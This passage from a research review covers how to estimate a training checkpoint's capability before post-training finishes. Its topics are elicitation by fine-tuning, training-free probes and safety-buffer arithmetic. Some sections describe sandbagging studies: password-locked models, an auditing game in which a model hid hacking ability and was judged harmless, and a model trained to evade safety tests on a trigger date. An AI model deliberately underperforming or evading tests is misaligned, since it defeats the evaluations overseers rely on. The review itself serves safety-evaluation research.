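The mid-trained copy stayed ahead, so 100 billion tokens of SFT did not make up for skipping mid-training. Most of the benefit seems to come from the agent sessions. In an earlier experiment, 100 billion tokens of mid-training raised the SWE-bench Verified score by less than a point without agent sessions and by 3.8 points with them.

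Short SFT understated the finished model most on the hardest test, DeepSWE, which consists of long programming tasks written from scratch. The original Super model scored 6.4% on it after short SFT and 11.7% after full SFT, and the copy with 280 billion tokens of mid-training scored 15.7% after full SFT. The first score is about 40% of the last. On SWE-bench Verified, the original's score after short SFT was 96% of the mid-trained copy's score after full SFT (71.3% against 74.3%).

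The measured difference also depended on the scaffold. After 65 billion tokens of mid-training and a short round of SFT, Super was only 0.6 points better on SWE-bench Verified in the team's standard scaffold, but 8.6 points better on average in five others. A tester who used only the standard scaffold would have concluded that mid-training had added almost nothing.

Each of these comparisons is a single run, so differences of one or two points may be noise. Noise could explain the Terminal-Bench results, and perhaps why the mid-trained Super did slightly worse than the original on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro after full SFT. Singhal and colleagues did not give the original models an equal number of extra pre-training or SFT tokens, so part of the gain may come from extra training of any kind. They also tested only NVIDIA models, mostly on programming.

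Singhal and colleagues ran too little RL to show how much it would add. They ran 20 steps, less than 1% of the length of the longest Olmo 3 run, on two versions of Lightning. Neither version improved, though the mid-trained one stayed two to three points ahead on SWE-bench Verified.

### Teaching instead of revealing

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of teaching. (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.) The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, fine-tuned models on a single worked example from each of several tests. Most of the models then won nearly every game of tic-tac-toe. The opponent in this test always responds the same way, so a model can win by repeating the moves in the example.

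Teaching is harder to notice when the examples contain useful methods instead of answers. Testers can rule out some of it by training a copy of the model on one kind of task and testing it on another, where memorised solutions don't help. Taylor and colleagues trained an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion weights on one example from a programming benchmark, and its score on a set of reasoning tasks rose by 10 points. Training it on an example from the reasoning tasks instead raised the score by the same amount. One program is unlikely to have taught the model much about those tasks, so the training probably brought out something it could already do.

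When the training and test tasks have to be similar, the tester can use a weaker model as a control. Suppose a checkpoint's score rises from 5% to 45% after fine-tuning, and a much weaker model's score rises from 5% to 35% after fine-tuning on the same examples. The examples may account for about 30 points of the checkpoint's 40-point gain. If the weaker model reaches only 8%, the examples may account for very little of it. The comparison isn't exact, because a stronger model may learn more from the same examples.

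Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure teaching in bits. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records how surprising it finds the right answer. The tester adds up these values and subtracts the surprise that the final model would have on the same number of new examples:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L.

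Here ℓᵢ is the model's surprise at answer i just before it trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average surprise at new answers. The result, called excess description length (EDL), is the amount of information the model took from the examples and can use on new ones.

Suppose that two models start at 2 bits per answer and both end at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. The first stays at 2 bits for ten examples and then drops straight to 0.5, so its EDL is 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The second improves steadily throughout, so it averages 0.75 bits above its final level and its EDL is 750 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to learn fifty times as much from the data. Someone who stole the first model could bring out the ability with very few examples.

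Memorising answers raises EDL only if it helps the model with new questions. Learning a format also raises EDL, usually in a burst early in training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their paper covers only theory and toy models, and the measured EDL also depends on training settings such as the learning rate. A tester would still have to decide how many bits count as teaching.

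### Checkpoints in the wrong order

The best model after SFT is not always the best after RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights on mathematics, first with SFT and then with RL. In one set of Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. The table shows how well each of three measurements taken after SFT predicted the models' order after RL, given as a rank correlation.

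| Measurement after SFT | Llama, varying amount and repetition of data | Mistral, varying amount and repetition of data | Llama, varying choice of examples | Mistral, varying choice of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Loss on held-out examples | 0.94 | 0.90 | not comparable | not comparable |

Repeating training examples was one reason for the wrong predictions. Models that saw the same examples eight times scored higher after SFT than models that saw them twice, but did worse after RL. Training on only the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly and left less for RL to improve. For one Qwen3 model, SFT raised the score substantially but didn't improve the result after RL.

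*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same problem and attributes it to a mismatch in the data. SFT examples usually come from a source other than the model, while RL trains the model on its own attempts. Reweighting the SFT examples to correct for this raised pass@8 after RL by up to 30 points on AIME 2025.

Both studies mostly vary the SFT, whereas a tester applies the same SFT to different checkpoints, so the correlations may not carry over. They also cover mainly mathematics and fairly small models. Still, pass@64 on a tuned copy seems to predict the results of RL better than pass@1 does, and it requires only more sampling. A tester who wants to measure latent capability can use whichever recipe gives the highest score, provided that it doesn't teach the skill, but that recipe may be a poor choice for predicting finished capability.

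Longer pre-training can also make a model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the same instruction tuning to checkpoints from throughout OLMo-1B's pre-training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% worse on several standard tests. It was no better than the tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. A tester who looked only at the tuned checkpoints would have concluded that the last part of pre-training had made the model less capable.

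This seems to happen because the weights become more sensitive to changes. Springer and colleagues trained very small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had seen more text, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. In these runs, the learning rate always fell to zero before the test, whereas the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from different points in their learning-rate schedule, which could have affected the original comparison.

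It is unclear whether large models have this problem. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per weight. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a model with 30 billion weights had tuned scores that rose almost steadily up to 11.5 trillion tokens, or about 380 per weight. If the decline depends on this ratio, most large models may be far from the point where it begins.

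A lower learning rate can reduce the damage, but it also limits what the copy learns. Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each checkpoint and still saw the decline. If the base score rises while the tuned score falls, the tester should suspect the fine-tuning before concluding that the model has become less capable.

### Hiding an ability to see if it comes back

Nobody knows the full latent capability of a real checkpoint, so a tester can't check whether fine-tuning has brought out all of it. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. The researchers then fine-tuned the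 models without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, training repeatedly on one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Recovery on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each short answer contains less information. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that got it later, but they recovered too.

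Poor demonstrations limited recovery, no matter how many were used. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often did far worse than they did with the password. They note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons-related and cyber abilities, because those tests used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. A developer who fine-tunes a new checkpoint on data from its last model faces the same problem.

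RL recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding errors in code, without any demonstrations. It worked less well in mathematics, because the locked models there were imitating a model so weak that they rarely produced a correct solution for RL to reward.

The choice of tasks also mattered. Examples from one locked subject usually restored performance in the others, but examples from a subject that had never been locked did little. Taylor and colleagues found something similar in models with 70 billion weights. One team hid abilities in some of five models, and a second team tried to work out which ones. One model, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and one demonstration from almost any of them improved its scores on the others. Another, Oak, underperformed only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking exercises. Training Oak on other tests did not help, and the second team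 wrongly judged it to be harmless.

A demonstration of a hacking exercise would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time to set up training on tasks with tools. The password raised the score by only 13 points. The demonstration may have taught Oak something or brought out ability that the password didn't.

Two models with nothing hidden also gained 10 points on one test each, which made it hard to tell which models had something hidden. Measuring capability is easier because it only requires raising the score, whatever was keeping it low.

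Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. The refusals nearly disappeared, but scores on most tests fell. The same method had worked in earlier experiments, including those of Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025, though many of these used training data closer to the tests. A model that rarely refuses may therefore still score below its ability on a particular test.

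Later work uses models that should be harder to unlock. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one whose training also changes its internal activity when the password is missing. The paper also notes that writing the beginning of a locked model's answer partly restores the hidden ability without any training.

These results probably overstate how well light fine-tuning works on an unfinished checkpoint. The researchers had usually trained their models to do the task well before locking them, which may have made the ability easy to recover. A checkpoint that has never been trained on an agent session may need far more than one demonstration. If a model deliberately withholds effort during a test, its score is trustworthy only if the fine-tuning has removed that behaviour.

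### When an elicited score can bound the risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what a developer has to show before treating an elicited score as an upper limit. The argument applies to a fixed model in a fixed setting. As scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve, the developer has to repeat the test, and repeating it is only useful if the weights are still secure. A model in the middle of training isn't fixed, so a checkpoint's score can put an upper limit only on the risk from that checkpoint.

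The practice tasks also have to trigger the same underperformance as the test. Drawing both at random from a large pool would make this likely, but there are few dangerous tasks to draw from. If a developer has ten and trains on five, a problem that affects only one of the other five won't come up in training, just as Oak's didn't. Adding tasks closer to the test reduces this risk but makes the training more likely to teach the model something new. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to evade safety tests whenever it sees a certain date, which even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to do.

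Training must also reward the model for doing its best, and training on human demonstrations may not. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to work like the humans might do worse. RL lets a model find its own approach, but RL works only if someone can judge the results and the model tries a good approach at least occasionally.

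Even a good training signal doesn't guarantee that a short run will work. Redwood Research expects a few examples to remove simple habits such as refusing, but considers how well elicitation works a messy empirical question. It recommends testing the method on several kinds of model with deliberately hidden abilities, and it accepts some remaining error if the developer leaves a safety margin. But these tests can't measure how much a method misses when a model can do something that nobody has yet seen it do, because researchers can only hide an ability that they already know how to bring out.

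## Can a checkpoint's potential be estimated without training it?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a tester can rarely be sure how much of a higher score comes from ability the checkpoint already had. Several groups have tried to avoid this problem by testing the original weights in ways that suit a base model. For example, the model chooses between ready-made answers, or finishes a task that a stronger model has almost completed. The groups then use the results to predict how well the finished model will do.

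### Borrowing the start of a session

Because base models usually fail at the tool calls, Yu and colleagues let a stronger model do the early work of a programming task. They recorded successful sessions by three finished models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. In each session they looked for the decisive step, the first step after which the task's own tests pass:

T* = the smallest T in C for which V(P_T) = 1.

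C is the set of steps that changed the code, P_T is the code after step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Suppose a session changed the code at steps 4, 7, 9 and 11, and the tests fail after steps 4 and 7 but pass after step 9. Step 9 is then the decisive step. The base model receives the record of steps 1 to 8, and the tester knows at least one next action that solves the task.

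Yu and colleagues built three tests, or probes, around this step. The first measures the bits per byte (BPB) of the decisive action, given the recorded steps. A lower value means the model assigned the action a higher probability. The calculation skips the tool-call brackets and labels, so unfamiliar syntax doesn't count against the model. Measuring every step of the session instead of only the decisive one gave a slightly worse ranking of models. The other steps include detours and incidental edits that a good model need not reproduce.

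The second probe is a choice among patches. The model sees the recorded steps and four possible next actions. One is the decisive action, and the other three are attempts by other models that failed the tests. The model can write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and the tester then reads off the probability of each answer letter. This happens four times with the options in rotated order, so that each option appears once under each letter:

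score of an option = ¼ × Σ p(the option's letter in order r), for r = 1 to 4.

The highest-scoring option counts as the model's choice. The result is the share of questions where that choice is the decisive action. Random guessing would give 25%.

In the third probe, the base model continues each session K times, taking at most three steps per attempt. The result is pass@K, the share of sessions in which at least one attempt passes the tests. Any working fix counts as a success here, while BPB scores only the recorded fix and may therefore favour models that write like the model in the recording.

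The third probe needs no training, but it does need elicitation: Yu and colleagues told the model to make exactly one edit and supplied the opening characters of its tool call. In a trial on eight sessions, supplying those characters raised the share of outputs that the software could read as an action from 27% to 50%. Half the outputs still could not be read, so the score depends partly on whether the model gets the format right.

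### How well the rankings hold up

Yu and colleagues applied the probes to ten base models and compared the rankings with those of the finished models. The table shows rank correlations for probes built from DeepSWE sessions and for two ordinary programming tests. In RepoBench, a model completes code within a larger project.

| Test of the base model | Finished SWE-bench Verified scores | Finished Terminal-Bench scores |
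|---|---|---|
| BPB of the decisive action | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Choice among patches | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| pass@32 from the recorded steps | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| RepoBench | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| HumanEval | −0.394 | −0.571 |

A correlation of 0.964 across ten models would result from three pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapping places. Yu and colleagues also ran six of the ten models from start to finish in an ordinary scaffold, and five scored zero. The probes therefore recover information that an end-to-end test misses.

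It is less clear that they beat the best ordinary test. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error, but a standard approximation puts the 95% range for the correlation at roughly 0.85 to 0.99 for BPB and 0.4 to 0.96 for RepoBench, so the ranges overlap. When the sessions came from SWE-bench Pro, the correlation stayed at 0.96 for BPB but fell to 0.61 for the choice among patches.

A probe also predicts best for the kind of task it came from. The probes ranked Kimi K2's base model fifth or sixth of the ten. The finished model ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. A developer worried about cyberattacks would presumably need recordings of attacks rather than software repairs.

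The ten models were also fairly easy to tell apart, since their finished scores ranged from 38.8% to 80.6%. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tried to rank much more similar models. They made 50 versions of a model with a billion weights by training it on another 100 billion tokens with different objectives, data mixtures and filters. They then fine-tuned each version and checked how often each measurement taken beforehand correctly predicted the better model in a pair. They compared all 1,225 pairs, and guessing would be right half the time.

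| Measurement before fine-tuning | Common sense | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Five solved examples, then questions with documents supplied | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five measurements | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Perplexity, like BPB, measures how badly a model predicts text. Here, a tester would have done better by picking the model with the worse perplexity. One likely reason is that some versions were trained to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token, which could raise their ordinary perplexity without making them any worse to fine-tune. BPB probably worked better for Yu and colleagues because they measured it on an action known to solve the task, and because their models differed far more in ability.

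Even the classifier picked the wrong model in about a quarter of pairs, and was least reliable when the two fine-tuned models scored about the same. By comparison, pass@32 on the DeepSWE sessions ordered 41 of the 45 pairs of models correctly, with two ties and two errors. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are probably more like the pairs that Zeng and colleagues compared, so a developer should expect more mistakes than the results for the ten models suggest.

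### A good ranking from bad questions

An earlier benchmark, *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), also used recorded sessions, turning them into nearly 6,000 multiple-choice and text-completion questions on software engineering and web research. In some, the model picks the best plan for installing a program, where the wrong plans have steps missing, added or out of order. In others, it writes the next command in a session, which must match the recorded one exactly.

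APTBench was built because ordinary tests were poor predictors of how well a model would work as an agent. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but once finished, their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points. APTBench scores tracked the finished models' scores much more closely than MMLU did.

Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions and judged 727 of them (43.2%) invalid because the official answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. In one question, two options had identical text, but only one counted as correct. They judged 90.5% of the questions about handling installation errors invalid. The exact percentages are open to doubt because the audit relied on automated review and the team was presenting a rival test, but the examples they give are plain mistakes.

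Despite these faults, APTBench ranked the same ten base models about as well as the newer probes did. Its rank correlation with the finished models' SWE-bench Verified scores was 0.879 for the software questions and 0.903 for the research questions, compared with 0.867 for the choice among patches. The similarity between a base model's answers to research questions in Chinese and the reference answers was one of the best predictors of how well the finished model would repair software. Its correlation was 0.988, higher than that of any probe built from DeepSWE sessions.

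APTBench has more than a dozen scores, so one of them could reach a correlation of 0.988 partly by luck. But the more likely explanation is that strong models tend to be good at many things, so any sufficiently hard and varied test can rank ten very different models. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a probe measures the ability it is named after. This matters more to a safety tester than to a developer choosing a base model, because a dangerous skill may not increase with general ability.

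### Keeping the best of several formats

Format failures can occur even in a test designed for base models. The largest GLM-4.5 model scored exactly zero on the APTBench task of writing the next command in a software repair, while a smaller model from the same family scored 27%. The larger model scored 43% on a similar task about installing software, so it evidently could write commands.

*No Second Run* describes a simple safeguard, running each benchmark in several formats and keeping the highest score. For multiple-choice questions, the team might give five solved examples, give only an instruction, or compare the probabilities of the options without having the model write anything. For programming, the model either continues a bare function heading or follows an instruction, with or without the heading already in place. The best format for HumanEval changed during training, so a tester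 who chose one format at the start would have mistaken some changes in how well that format suited the model for changes in ability.

Keeping the highest score biases the result upwards, because the highest of several noisy scores is often a lucky one. If five formats all have a true score of 50% and independent errors of about 2 points, the highest will average about 52.3%. For a safety test, this is a small error in the cautious direction. A tester can remove it by choosing the format on half the questions and reporting that format's score on the other half.

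Taking the maximum score across several formats works for exams and short programs, and it requires only a few extra test runs. It doesn't help with long agentic tasks, because none of the formats in *No Second Run* involves tools, and if every format fails, the maximum is still zero.

### Tasks without an automatic check

The decisive step exists only where software can check the work. No program can run a plan for a laboratory procedure and report whether it succeeds. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, replace the software tests with written criteria. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion, and another checks it. The first model then writes a worse answer of about the same length that breaks between one and five criteria and meets the rest. The score is

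S = the share of pairs for which p(better answer | question) > p(worse answer | question).

Li and colleagues made 28,683 such pairs on medicine, law and finance, complicated instructions, and creative writing. They checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed with 92% of the labels. Across base models with 4 billion to a trillion weights, the scores correlated above 0.9 with the finished models' results on ordinary versions of the same benchmarks.

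In a small test, they also trained three Qwen models with reinforcement learning (RL) for 200 steps on medical questions. The results ranked the models in the same order as the earlier scores, and a model with 4 billion weights beat an older one with 7 billion, as predicted. Three models are too few to show much more than that.

The older 7-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even on pairs where the worse answer had three or five faults. With thousands of pairs, chance can't explain this. The model may have had trouble with the format, which showed it both answers labelled A and B, or it may have preferred some feature of the worse answers. Either way, its score reflects more than its ability to recognise quality.

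Experts could write criteria for dangerous biology in the same way, and the base model would only have to recognise a good protocol, not produce one. Nobody has yet shown that the correlation holds in this field. A finished model that can recognise a sound protocol may still fail to guide a novice through it.

### From a ranking to a threshold

Li and colleagues define their task as ranking models, and Yu and colleagues treat rank as enough for a developer to choose a checkpoint. A capability threshold is a fixed level, so a safety team must convert the probe's result into a predicted score. The table shows how hard that is. The probe columns use DeepSWE sessions, and all figures are percentages.

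| Model | Base: choice among patches | Base: pass@32 from recorded steps | Finished: SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.3 | 45.8 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.2 | 40.0 | 79.0 |
| Hy3 | 50.8 | 26.7 | 78.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.5 | 21.7 | 71.3 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 46.1 | 26.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 38.8 | 25.0 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-Super | 41.2 | 14.2 | 60.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 35.6 | 10.8 | 57.6 |
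| Gemma-4-26B | 34.8 | 10.8 | 52.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 28.7 | 2.5 | 38.8 |

Hy3 and Nemotron-Ultra had the same pass@32, but only Hy3 would have crossed a threshold set at a finished score of 75%. A tester could fit a straight line to the ten models and use it to predict the finished score of an eleventh. The published figures imply a 95% range of about 9 points either way for predictions from BPB, and about 14 points for predictions from pass@32. Even these ranges assume that the new model gets post-training much like that of the other ten. If post-training methods improve, the same probe result will lead to a higher finished score, and the old line will underestimate it.

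A ranking is more useful if the developer already has a finished model that it considers safe. The developer can run the same probe on that model's base version and on the new checkpoint. If the new checkpoint does clearly worse, that is some evidence that its finished version will be less capable, provided that the developer doesn't post-train it much more extensively. If it does about as well or better, the developer can treat the result as a trigger for fuller evaluation. This resembles the benchmark comparison that the Frontier Model Forum describes, but uses a test better suited to base models.

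### Early checkpoints and new abilities

Yu and colleagues; Qin, Xi and colleagues; and Li and colleagues all validated their tests on completed base models. An early checkpoint could fail these tests for reasons that have little to do with its potential. OLMo-1B still couldn't answer multiple-choice questions by letter after training on nearly a trillion tokens, so a checkpoint like it would score near 25% when choosing among patches, regardless of what it knew about code. A high learning rate makes predictions slightly worse, which would raise BPB, although averaging recent checkpoints before testing should help. Many APTBench prompts are also longer than 16,000 tokens, whereas the model described in *No Second Run* trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens for most of its run.

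The probes built on recorded sessions also need a recording of a successful attempt. For software repairs, Yu and colleagues could get these from the best finished models available. But if no model has yet carried out a certain kind of attack, there is no session to replay. Human experts could record their own attempts, much as some APTBench questions already draw on written installation instructions, but this would be slow and the recordings would be dangerous to keep. A developer could instead use easier tasks that its last model can solve, but it would have to assume that progress on those tasks predicts progress on the harder ones.

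Easier tasks can hide differences between the strongest models. When Yu and colleagues built the third probe from SWE-bench Verified sessions, its rank correlation with the finished models' scores was 0.988 with 16 attempts and fell to 0.906 with 32. With 32 attempts, Nemotron-Ultra tied with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 83.7%, although their finished versions are 10 points apart. On such a test, a checkpoint that will surpass every existing model could score about the same as one that will only match them.

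## How do safety buffers work, and how large must they be?

Light fine-tuning and training-free probes both leave a developer unsure how capable the finished model will be. Developers can allow for this by setting the evaluation trigger below the capability threshold, and the gap between the two is the safety buffer. If the buffer is wide enough, the model reaches the trigger before it crosses the threshold, even if the test missed some ability and training continued afterwards.

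Anthropic's 2023 policy combined several kinds of buffer. One was to make the warning tests easier than the dangerous behavior. The company worried about models that could gather resources, act on their own plans and avoid being shut down. An expert could finish each test task in roughly two to eight hours, and one task only required writing a program that spreads to almost undefended machines on a small network. A model should manage such tasks well before it becomes a real danger.

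The pass mark was low too. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a 10% success rate could easily be raised much higher. The model reached the trigger once it had passed half of the tasks.

Anthropic defined its intended buffer in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. It aimed for a factor of six, so a model that just set off the trigger would need about six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. The company didn't explain why passing half of the tasks should correspond to a gap of that size.

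A buffer can also be a period of time. If a developer expects a model to reach the threshold in twelve months and needs eight months to prepare its safeguards, it has four months to spare.

### What the buffer has to cover

A model keeps improving during a test as well as between tests. At constant computing power, the total compute spent on a training run grows in proportion to the number of days. Over a two-week evaluation, that total grows by a factor of 1.7 if the evaluation begins on day 20 of pre-training, and by a factor of 1.2 if it begins on day 60.

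The buffer also has to cover gains from later post-training and scaffolding, including those from a checkpoint's remaining training stages and from whatever a thief could add to a stolen model.

Weak elicitation is a separate problem, in which a test understates what the model can already do. In work by Singhal and colleagues, tests with one standard scaffold missed most of the capability that mid-training had added.

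Finally, test results are noisy. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, warns in an example evaluation protocol that success rates can vary a lot between runs, even with the same agent and prompt. It recommends repeating the tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early. A developer who doesn't want to do this should treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

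The five placeholder tasks in Anthropic's policy show how much noise can matter. A model with a 10% chance of success on every try, the rate Anthropic had in mind, would pass any given task within ten tries 65% of the time. It would pass at least three of the five tasks 77% of the time, so it would fail to set off the trigger in almost one test out of four. A model with half that success rate would still set it off about a third of the time.

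Testing with more tasks and more attempts reduces noise, so it is usually a better way to deal with noise than widening the buffer. But it does not account for growth between tests or for techniques that nobody has applied yet.

### The arithmetic

Let r be the factor by which effective compute can grow between one test and the next. Let g be the gain from techniques applied after the test and e the shortfall in elicitation, both expressed as equivalent factors of effective compute. If e is 2, the model would have performed like one with twice the effective compute had it been better elicited.

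The worst case is a model that scores just below the trigger, because training then continues until the next test. By that time, growth has multiplied the model's effective compute by r and later techniques have multiplied it by g. The model was also e times better than it looked at the start. It stays below the threshold only if

trigger × r × g × e ≤ threshold,

so the buffer has to satisfy

threshold / trigger ≥ r × g × e.

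| Growth between tests (r) | Later techniques (g) | Missed by elicitation (e) | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 units of effective compute and the buffer is sixfold, which puts the trigger at about 167. A test at 160 units gives no warning. The next test, at 640 units, gives a warning while the model still appears to be below the threshold. But if elicitation understated the model's abilities by a factor of two in effective compute, they are already equivalent to 1,280 units, and the warning comes too late.

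The formula leaves out noise and multiplies the factors together. Multiplying them may be too pessimistic, since a later technique may bring out the same ability that weak elicitation missed, and each gain should count only once. If a developer fine-tunes a checkpoint before testing it, the score already includes part of the benefit of post-training, and g should cover only the rest.

The right value of g also depends on what the developer is about to do. METR gives the example of publishing a model's weights, which requires an allowance for any fine-tuning that other people might do. A model that stays on the company's servers needs a smaller allowance, because the company can retest it whenever post-training or scaffolding improves. If someone steals the model, the company can't retest the stolen copy, so g has to cover improvements for as long as that copy remains useful.

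### Anthropic's factors of four and six

In 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It also promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. With r = 4, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for g and e together.

Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could safely continue during an evaluation. A two-week evaluation that starts on day 60 uses up a factor of 1.2 of that extra room, which leaves about 1.2 for everything else.

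Whether this was enough depends on which gains the fourfold interval already included. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed to perform as well without any improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. If better fine-tuning makes a model perform as though it had three times the compute, its effective compute has tripled and the next test is nearly due. The interval therefore already includes gains from the company's own fine-tuning, and adding them to g would count them twice.

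In practice, the value of g depends heavily on how a developer measures effective compute. Anthropic gave loss on a test set as an example. Instruction tuning or reasoning training can greatly improve a model's score on a long task while hardly improving its loss on ordinary text. A developer who uses loss as the measure will miss most of these gains and must include them in g.

The definition also left out scaffolding and tools, which Anthropic covered only through its tests every three months. It also couldn't include what someone who stole the model might do with it later. Anthropic's threshold allowed for post-training that cost up to 1% of the original training cost, but only with the best techniques known at the time.

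The company recognized some of these problems. It promised to fine-tune mid-run checkpoints before testing them, and considered giving them full fine-tuning once models became more dangerous. It also suggested testing after every twofold increase at higher safety levels, or widening the buffer to keep up with progress in post-training. Testing twice as often helps a great deal, because a sixfold buffer with r = 2 leaves a factor of 3 to cover later gains and weak elicitation.

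### What later techniques have been worth

Nobody can measure g in advance, but researchers have estimated how much past techniques added. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such gains as a factor of training compute. They took a model trained with compute C and applied a technique to it. They then estimated the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score:

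compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, tool use therefore helped as much as increasing the training compute more than 20-fold, while teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1% of its original training compute.

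Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and many matched an increase of more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning for them usually took less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. If g is 5 and tests come after every fourfold increase in compute, the buffer has to be a factor of 20, even with perfect elicitation.

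The researchers took their results from papers that introduced new techniques, rather than running their own experiments. Those papers' authors had reason to choose tests on which their techniques did well. Many of the models also had too little training data for their size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and the techniques look better in comparison. This applied to chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. The researchers put its gain above 9 on many benchmarks, but got much lower estimates from another set of models.

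The examples date from 2023 or earlier. Post-training now normally includes tool use and step-by-step reasoning, so tests of a finished model already include their effects. Those effects still matter for a bare checkpoint, which has had none of this training.

### One model before and after post-training

In the same month as its protocol, METR (2024) published an experiment on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers, answering research questions and a few hacking exercises. It gave the same simple scaffold to the base version of GPT-4 and to two versions OpenAI had released. The base version solved about 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version about 30%. METR reports a difference of 26 percentage points, presumably calculated from unrounded scores.

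METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It gave the June 2023 model more tools and better prompts. It also trained a second copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

The 26 points show how misleading a test of a bare base model can be, and METR concluded that testers should first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent. The 8 points suggested that once a company has done this fine-tuning well, outsiders find it hard to add much more. But poor choices could easily lower a score. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

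METR found that OpenAI's post-training had helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. Together, these results suggest that post-training helped very roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably differ in more than compute.

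Both of METR's results could be too high or too low. METR may have exaggerated the difference between the versions, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and left out some kinds of task on which a newer model never succeeded. But it may have understated the difference, because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and didn't train the agent on human demonstrations. It also thought dangerous tasks might leave more room for improvement, because OpenAI was less likely to have trained for them.

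The small gain from METR's own efforts has held up worst because it came from a model without reasoning training, and no scaffold could have shown what that training would add. The larger gain has held up better, judging by the even wider gaps that Yu and colleagues found in later models.

### Forecasts and reasoning models

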